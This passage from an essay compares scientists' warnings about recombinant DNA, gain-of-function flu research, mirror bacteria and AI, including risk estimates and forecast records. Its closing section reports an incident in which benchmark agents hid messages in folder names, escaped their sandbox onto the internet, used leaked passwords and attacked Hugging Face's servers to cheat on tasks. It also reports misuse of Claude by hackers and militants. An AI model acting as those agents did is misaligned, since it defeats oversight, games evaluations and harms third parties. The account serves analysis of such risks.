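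Part of Wright's evidence is the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting at which scientists discussed how to test the hazards. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows summarised Wright's article about the meeting in a column for Grist. The participants considered using bacteria that would thrive in the test animals, the worst case, but chose a weakened strain. One said that known pathogens would take them "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and someone wanted a slick experiment that would suit The New York Times.

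These remarks are damaging because they show that some of the scientists were thinking about headlines when they chose the test. The choice can be defended on other grounds. Laboratories cloned genes in K-12 and its weakened relatives, so a test with those strains measured the risk people actually faced. Injecting mice with cloned viral DNA was also much harsher than any likely accident. But these arguments apply only to the bacteria that scientists meant to use. A test with a strain that thrives in the gut would have shown what might happen if the DNA moved into wild bacteria, the question left open at Falmouth.

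Meadows adds that the weakened bacteria gave some of the animals tumours, and that the results never appeared in a major journal. The second claim looks wrong if she meant the tumour tests on hamsters, which the same group published in *Science* in September 1979. The *Science* papers of that March had already included the infections from the phage with two copies of the virus. Her column is also unreliable on Cambridge. It says the city forbade the laboratories, but the council only halted some of the work for a few months.

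The charge that the NIH played down awkward results is stronger when applied to its publicity. According to the column in Grist, the research was described as "perfectly safe" at an NIH press conference in 1979. Tests of one virus in one species of bacteria could not have shown that. The New York Times was fair in reporting that the risks were considerably less than people had feared.

### How the rules came down

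The order of events gives Wright some further support. The NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines on 22 December 1978, ten weeks before Rowe and Martin's papers came out. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those the agency considered least hazardous. The NIH did not propose a systematic programme for assessing the risks until April 1979. Officials may have known Rowe and Martin's results before publication, but they relied mainly on the Falmouth consensus and several years of work without an accident.

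However, the NIH sought public comment before making the change. By Talbot's account, the proposed revision of July 1978 filled 136 pages of the Federal Register, and the NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people. It received 170 responses and held a public hearing. The revision also brought in outsiders. The advisory committee, which had begun as 14 scientists, now had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Every local safety committee had to include two people from the surrounding community.

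The most important change may have been a procedure that let anyone propose an amendment to the rules, which the committee would debate in public after a comment period of at least 30 days. The NIH amended the rules about every three months after that, nearly always to loosen them. By 1983 many more kinds of experiment were exempt, and by the time Grace wrote in 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

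Companies did not have to follow the guidelines unless they took federal money or a local law applied. Many people expected them to cut corners. Berg recalled that they followed the rules more carefully than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to avoid a scandal. He also thought people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products. Wright would agree with that explanation, though she is less happy that it happened.

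### What harm has followed

No one has traced an epidemic or a cluster of cancers to a recombinant organism that escaped from a laboratory. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years without any demonstrated hazard. In 2004 Berg put the number of experiments in the hundreds of millions and said none had caused a documented danger to public health.

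If *N* independent experiments produce no disaster, the highest risk per experiment that is still reasonably consistent with the record comes from

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 100 million experiments, the limit on the risk of each is three in 100 million. But most of those experiments involved harmless genes in E. coli K-12. If only one in a million was of the kind that worried people in 1974, the record covers just 100 of them, and the limit for each rises to about 3%. Doctors could also have missed a slight increase in a common cancer that takes decades to develop. The clean record is therefore much better evidence about ordinary gene cloning than about the most dangerous kinds.

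Recombinant organisms have hurt people in other ways:

- Several laboratory workers have accidentally infected themselves with recombinant strains of vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. The infections did not spread widely.
- In 1989 a batch of illnesses linked to the food supplement L-tryptophan affected more than 1,500 Americans and killed more than 30. Campaigners such as the lawyer behind *Altered Genes, Twisted Truth* blame genetic engineering, because the Japanese manufacturer had used engineered bacteria. It had also cut back on filtering at about the same time, so investigators could not separate the two causes. Either way, a chemical contaminant did the damage, and the bacteria did not infect anyone.
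- In trials in Paris and London that began around 2000, doctors treated 20 boys who had a fatal immune disorder with an engineered virus. Five of them developed leukaemia after the virus inserted itself near genes that control cell growth, and one died.

The leukaemia cases are the closest anything has come to the original fear, since foreign DNA carried by a virus turned human cells cancerous. But doctors had deliberately put billions of viral particles into the patients' cells to treat a disease that would otherwise have killed most of them. The cases confirm the fifth step of Berg's chain but provide almost no evidence about the first four.

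Accidents could also have turned out worse. Church told Grace about an experiment in which researchers added an immune-system gene to mousepox and unexpectedly made the virus more dangerous to mice. He thought it possible but very unlikely that someone would make a dangerous organism by mistake, because it would also have to escape and survive in the wild. He doubted that Berg's hybrid would have survived even if it could have caused disease.

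Church worried more about people who meant to do harm, and here the fears of the 1970s were well founded. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA to work on more virulent microbes and strains resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. Baltimore had kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. He later said that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and that worry about artificial organisms had probably drawn attention away from natural ones.

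### What the caution cost

The first delay came from Berg's decision in 1971. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that by the time his student Mertz went to Cold Spring Harbor that June, she had isolated a suitable plasmid and shown that she could put its DNA back into *E. coli*. If the rest of her plan had worked, which is doubtful, she might have cloned foreign DNA a year or more before Cohen and Boyer.

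The moratorium lasted only about seven months, but the rules that followed held up some work for years. Watson remembered a delay of a couple of years during which he "just thought about regulations, not about science". He had signed the call for a moratorium in 1974 but came to regard the attempt at self-regulation as a mistake. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because he had no P4 laboratory at home in which to clone the human insulin gene. The attempt failed. A rival group working with Genentech, Boyer's company, succeeded first by using a gene made from chemicals, which the rules treated much more leniently.

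Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay to the human version probably caused few deaths. A delay to recombinant growth hormone may have done more harm. Until 1985 doctors used hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses, and some batches carried Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. In France more than 100 people died after treatment with contaminated hormone, most of it from the early 1980s. If the restrictions of the 1970s delayed the recombinant hormone by even a year, they may have contributed to some of those deaths. Nobody has shown that they caused such a delay, and clinical trials and manufacturing also took years.

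The rules did, however, improve laboratory safety in general. Grace found that biochemists and others had been entering the field without any training in handling microbes. Their habits shocked experienced microbiologists, and the guidelines forced the newcomers to learn. Berg also thought that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, which probably helped them avoid a federal law that would have been much harder to loosen.

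### False alarm or reasonable precaution?

The danger from ordinary cloning in K-12 was very small with or without the rules. Defenders of Asilomar can say that nothing went wrong because people were careful, which would make this another self-defeating prophecy, but for once there is enough evidence to test that claim. The precautions could not have changed how long K-12 survives in a human gut or how badly cloned polyoma infects a mouse. And if containment had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have begun to appear after 1978, when the rules were loosened and the number of experiments rose enormously, but it did not.

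That does not mean the scientists of 1974 were foolish. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by the hazards that failed to appear or the benefits that arrived later. He is right if the question is whether the decision was reasonable, but we need the later evidence to judge whether it did any good. Berg said 25 years afterwards that "we overestimated the risks", but that with no data it had been sensible to be prudent. He also told Grace that his committee had privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, though nobody could say the risk was zero.

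Even when a risk is small, its size matters a great deal. Suppose the worst plausible outbreak would have killed 100,000 people. If a year of unrestricted work had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing it, the expected loss was 100 lives, and a short pause was a small sacrifice by comparison. If the chance was one in a million, the expected loss was a tenth of a life, and almost any delay to a useful medicine would have done more harm. "Little or no risk" could describe either chance, and Berg's committee never said which it had in mind.

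Grace leaves the question open but tentatively sides with the scientists of the time, because most of the relevant ones thought the concern worth acting on. This is a weak reason, since their judgment is what is in dispute. A better reason is that the pause was short, and in 1974 nobody had tested whether a tumour virus could escape from *E. coli* and still function. Some of Berg's colleagues say they should have known better, and they have a point about K-12. Anderson and Smith already had evidence at Asilomar that the strain was weak, and the organisers could have asked for such evidence before they called for a moratorium.

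The later restrictions are harder to defend. After Falmouth, the NIH took 18 months to relax rules based largely on doubts about K-12. The unanswered question about wild strains justified some of that delay, but the agency spent most of it on drafts, comments and hearings. It published no direct test of the question before relaxing the rules.

The precautions also probably would not have been enough if the danger had been real. Grace imagines a laboratory that lets an organism escape about once a month, and safety measures that halve the chance. The measures would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. The Asilomar scheme suited moderate dangers that people could notice and correct, and it worked because recombinant DNA turned out to be even less dangerous than that.

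In February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, scientists and others returned to Asilomar to reconsider its approach. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by one of the organisers, argues that the biologists of 1975 equated containment with safety. That made sense for bacteria in a flask, but it offers no guidance on engineered crops, or on microbes that companies hope to release to clean up pollution, because these are meant to live outdoors. The safety of such organisms is still disputed, and *Regulating Genetic Engineering* (2015) denies that scientists have reached any genuine consensus. Half a century of safe cloning in K-12 can't settle the dispute, since K-12 is safe largely because it survives poorly outside the laboratory.

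## Influenza experiments and mirror life: biologists' later warnings

Pollack and Berg warned about experiments in their own field. In two later disputes, the scientists closest to the work reacted in opposite ways. Virologists who made bird flu more transmissible in 2011 defended their research while other biologists warned against it. In 2024, some of the researchers who had hoped to build cells from mirror-image molecules asked that nobody do so.

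### Bird flu that spreads between ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that was contagious among ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result independently. Both wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should look for.

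*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that a US government advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers but later accepted revised versions. In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted more than eight months according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The virologists had not decided that their experiments were too dangerous, although the pause resembled the moratorium before Asilomar. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes how 22 of the virologists then proposed similar work on another bird flu, H7N9.

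The critics organised as the Cambridge Working Group in July 2014, after US federal laboratories had reported safety lapses with smallpox, anthrax and bird flu. Their statement, quoted in RT Magazine's *Scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens*, said the lapses showed the "fallibility" of even the most secure laboratories. The group wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic strains until someone had measured the risks. A rival group called Scientists for Science, which included many virologists, answered that researchers could do such work safely. In October the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS.

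Some of the critics were virologists too, but few worked on making influenza more transmissible. The best-known critic, Marc Lipsitch, was a Harvard epidemiologist who knew a great deal about how influenza spreads and had no experiments of this kind at stake.

### Two estimates from the same accident records

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. For the first number, they used US records from 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections in high-security (BSL3) laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. For the second they took a range of 5% to 60% from models of influenza outbreaks:

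$$0.002 \times (0.05 \text{ to } 0.6) \approx 0.0001 \text{ to } 0.001$$

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on such a virus would have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic. They assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the resulting death toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The expected number of deaths was therefore between 2,000 and 1.6 million for each year that one laboratory did this work.

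In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same US records and calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is about 40 million times lower than theirs. Seven assumptions account for the whole difference:

| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
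|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, the records show none, and his laboratory has ten workers instead of the average 34 | 14 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteria laboratories |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination protects workers | 3 | Many workers in the records already had vaccines, so this counts the benefit twice |
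| Antiviral drugs protect workers after an exposure | 5 | This also counts a benefit twice, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if the drugs work on the new strain |
| Quarantine limits contact with other people | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone has to notice the infection |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | The point of using ferrets was to learn about people |

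In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby also showed that Fouchier had misinterpreted the absence of infections. As with the clean record of gene cloning, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years would still be consistent with a risk of 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, only slightly below the 0.2% they had started with. The US records also leave out infections in other countries, such as those of researchers who caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing between 2003 and 2004.

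Fouchier's largest mistake was probably to multiply together the risk reductions from safeguards that can all fail at once. If a worker does not notice an infection, nobody gives the drugs or orders the quarantine. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it works in the other nine cases. In three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, staff sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they thought it was harmless. Safety cabinets and vaccinated workers in the laboratories that sent the material could not have protected anyone in the laboratories that received it.

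Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses, several of which they listed. It treats Fouchier's laboratory as an ordinary BSL3 laboratory, which it was not, and assumes that a virus contagious in ferrets would be contagious in people. Suppose we divide their estimate of the risk by ten for Fouchier's cabinets and training, by another ten for drugs and quarantine, and by the factor of two he used for the difference between ferrets and people. The annual risk falls to between one in two million and one in 170,000, which is 200 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but still 200,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, the expected loss would be about 10 to 10,000 lives a year for one laboratory, so the experiments would need large benefits to justify them.

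Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to "Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?"*, argued that the experiments had proved H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals, and that this would help people prepare with better treatments, vaccines and surveillance. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that some governments had already been stockpiling H5N1 vaccine and that they could see no effect on policy from the experiments. The mutations also did not reliably have the same effect in other H5N1 viruses.

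Fouchier's argument that his work was safe weakened his case for its benefits. In 2011 he called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he was arguing that it would probably spread poorly in people. If that is true, the ferret results are a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people. He could still say that they taught virologists something about how influenza travels through the air, but that is a smaller benefit than warning of a pandemic.

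He also disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent, which gave him an interest in the answer. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for an assessment by people with no personal stake, and the National Institutes of Health hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to do one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives Gryphon's result as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident anywhere in US research of this type would cause a pandemic, or one such pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years.

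*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories worldwide making bird flu more transmissible in 2017. If all 14 had been in the United States and as safe as Fouchier thought his was, they would have caused an outbreak about once in two billion years. Gryphon's range is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's would be for several laboratories, but far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. Gryphon's authors were not very satisfied with the evidence either. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) called for basic research on laboratory accidents.

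The case shows that expertise can do little to narrow an estimate when the important numbers are missing. Fouchier knew his laboratory better than anyone, and Lipsitch knew more about epidemics. They had the same accident records and agreed on how to combine the probabilities, yet their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude because nobody had measured how well most of the safeguards worked.

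### The outbreak of 1977

Both sides also argued about an outbreak that may have begun with scientists. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus that had disappeared from people twenty years earlier came back and spread around the world. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it had most likely been kept frozen in the intervening years.

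Fouchier cites *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) for the argument that the 1977 outbreak came from a laboratory accident. He replies that nobody knows what happened. Laboratories had little containment then, and researchers were testing both weakened and ordinary strains on people, so the virus may not have escaped from anything like a modern secure laboratory.

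He is right that the outbreak is little evidence of how often such laboratories have accidents, and it is almost none if it began with a vaccine trial. But it supports Lipsitch's view of what happens after a release, because health authorities did not stop the virus from reaching most of the world. It also makes Fouchier's assurance that there had been no recorded release in over a century of influenza research less comforting, because if scientists did release the virus in 1977, they left no public record of it.

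### From a pause to a ban

The US government ended its funding pause in December 2017 and reviewed such experiments case by case. Scientists remained divided, and *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, an editorial from December 2023, says the controversy "was never resolved". The argument had revived with Covid-19, because some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory while others thought the evidence pointed to an animal origin.

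In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. In a policy dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for it. The ban covers seven kinds of result, including making an agent more transmissible, helping it defeat immunity and recreating an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline projects. Agencies have 180 days to write detailed guidance, and the earlier suspensions stay in force until they do. The policy does not ban privately funded work, because such a ban would require new legislation.

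Wain-Hobson, a virologist who had long criticised the ferret experiments, welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Lipsitch was less pleased. 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes him as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This supports the complaint that officials had gone well beyond the experiments that started the dispute.

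### Researchers who gave up on mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

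In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous and that nobody should create them without convincing evidence that they would be safe. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology and that it could arrive in 10 to 30 years. One of these researchers, the University of Minnesota synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to create a mirror cell but changed direction in 2023, according to Common Dreams.

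The main fear is that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. Immune cells recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the cells' receptors would probably fit mirror-image molecules badly. The body also has to cut up bacterial proteins to produce a strong antibody response, and its enzymes have trouble cutting mirror proteins. Drug developers are interested in mirror proteins because they resist these enzymes, so that part of the argument has some experimental support.

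Animals and plants rely on similar recognition, so they might be vulnerable too. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria in soil and water might be unable to attack mirror ones. If mirror bacteria found enough food, they could keep spreading and infecting new hosts.

The same mismatch could also protect people. British government science advisers, cited in kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, pointed out that a mirror bacterium might have difficulty infecting ordinary cells. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because people with badly damaged immune systems can die of bacteria that are harmless to everyone else. A mirror bacterium could also digest few of the nutrients that ordinary life produces, so it might grow too slowly to do much damage. No mirror bacterium exists, so nobody can settle these questions by observing one.

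Official bodies have mostly taken the warning seriously. The same article reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that mirror life could be catastrophic, while the World Health Organization thought it was at least a decade away and would require major breakthroughs. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating it. The US funding ban of that month also covers mirror organisms, though only in a footnote. As of September 2026, no government was known to have passed a law against them, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the work so early.

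They agree much more about the organism itself. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating it is a bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Deciding where to stop the research is harder, because work on useful mirror molecules could also bring a mirror cell closer. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, but detection would not stop it from spreading.

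Adamala gave up a research aim of her own, which is good evidence that she believed the warning. But she gave up less than the virologists would have. A mirror cell was at least a decade away, and she could keep trying to build ordinary artificial cells. Fouchier had a working laboratory, trained staff and grants that depended on his experiments. This contrast fits Pollack's remark about explaining away worries that threatened his own research, but it does not show whether Adamala or Fouchier judged the danger correctly.

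The mirror life group also had broader expertise than the biologists at Asilomar. It included immunologists and ecologists as well as people who build cells, so it was better qualified to judge what a new organism might do outside the laboratory. But in its *Science* article the group, like Berg's committee, did not say how likely a catastrophe was. If everyone follows its advice, no one will ever make a mirror bacterium that could show whether the fear was justified. Researchers can still test parts of the argument on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, much as Rowe and Martin used a mouse virus to test one step in the chain of events that Berg feared.

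## AI researchers' warnings and how their forecasts have fared

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, but AI companies already sell the technology that some of their own researchers are warning about. Observers can therefore check parts of the AI warnings as the systems improve.

### Who is warning, and of what

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability or date.

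In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio also backed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures.

Employees of the AI companies made a more cautious request on 28 July 2026, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They expected AI to take over much of the work of AI research and saw a real risk that progress would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that progress, according to the text reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder notes that the signatories did not ask for a pause and disagree about much else. One signatory compared the danger to atmospheric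 ignition.

A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Almost half (533) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but also a recruiter, salespeople and a content producer, who did not do research or engineering. The list can't show what share of researchers agree, because nobody counted those who chose not to sign.

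In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into another company, Hugging Face. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

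Others gave starker warnings. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions, then said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

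These warnings include the claims that AI is improving fast, that people will misuse it, that AI systems will act outside their instructions, that people will lose control of them, and that this could end in extinction. Someone can accept the first three claims and still reject the last.

### Researchers who disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He led AI research at Meta for years and left in 2025 to start his own company, so he is as much an insider as anyone who signed the letters.

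LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. Separately, he thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will be able to build limits into more capable systems, much as they learned to make jet engines safe.

The first argument is less reassuring now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept up a complicated plan for days without needing to understand the physical world. The second argument is harder to test, but the incident also counts somewhat against it, since the agents did harm without any apparent desire to dominate.

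Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics outside the AI companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even very capable AI will change the world slowly, because businesses and governments take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means, such as monitoring AI systems and giving them no more access than they need. They also oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies, because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

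Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that companies exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI. He also signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, since an unreliable system can still be dangerous.

### Progress has been faster than most forecasters expected

The best record of AI forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 80 experts on AI or other possible threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) gave probabilities for events over the next few years and for disasters by 2100. The institute scored the short-term forecasts in a 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

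Both groups underestimated AI. On four benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported such a result in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question was therefore 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both very poor.

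The experts also thought AI was more likely to cause extinction by 2100, with a median estimate of 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and across all subjects the two groups did about equally well.

A forecaster can expect rapid progress and still think that engineers will keep AI under control, or expect slow progress and still think that control will eventually fail. The tournament therefore supports the claim that AI is improving fast but provides very little evidence about whether it will be dangerous.

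In spring 2026 the institute asked a newer panel when AI would outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened by 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert still underestimates progress. The true date may well be earlier, but nobody knows how to convert an error on a benchmark into a number of years.

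Some insiders have instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027, and in one of its two endings the AI kills everyone. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as they expected, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

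In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. A one-year delay is a small error compared with the superforecasters' misjudgment of the Olympiad, but the grading covers only the scenario's opening months, before its alarming events.

Amodei has also been too early. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the industry, although AI now writes a large share of the code at AI companies. His latest short-term forecast is that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

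That puts the danger between March and September 2027, but the forecast will be hard to score. Amodei said agents could become capable of this, without saying how likely they were to do it. If no botnet appears, he could reasonably say companies took more care because of the warning.

### Misuse, and the alarm over GPT-2

OpenAI raised an early alarm about misuse that now looks overstated. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-authored the GPT-2 paper.

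OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original no longer achieved much. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had found that readers rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

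Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 model since 2019, and nobody has traced a wave of fake news or fraud to it, so OpenAI's caution does not explain why it did so little harm. OpenAI was right about how language models would be misused, but it underestimated how capable a model had to be before misuse became a serious problem. People have since used much better models for the purposes it listed, and the company has published reports on scams and propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT.

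OpenAI's delay was short and probably did little damage, although it kept other researchers from checking the company's claims. Anima Anandkumar, then at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and hype while making its results harder to reproduce.

Evidence of serious misuse is now much stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude, its AI model, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude while writing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered others. When a test failed, they asked Claude to help find the cause, but they never got the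 weapon to work.

These cases show that dangerous people use AI and get some help from it. Neither comes close to the mass casualties some researchers fear. The militants' failure suggests that a chatbot's advice is a poor substitute for engineering experience, at least for now.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that AI systems will act outside their instructions comes from OpenAI's own laboratory. In July 2026 the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account:

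1. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.
2. On 8 July they found that they could leave each other messages in the names of folders on a shared server that supplied software. They also got onto the internet through that server.
3. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data, and the agents were looking for clues about ExploitGym.
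4. From 11 July they used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took more passwords.
5. On 19 July, after agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own network, a security alert led staff to the activity. OpenAI began stopping the tests.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others cheat.

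Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They went on because they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

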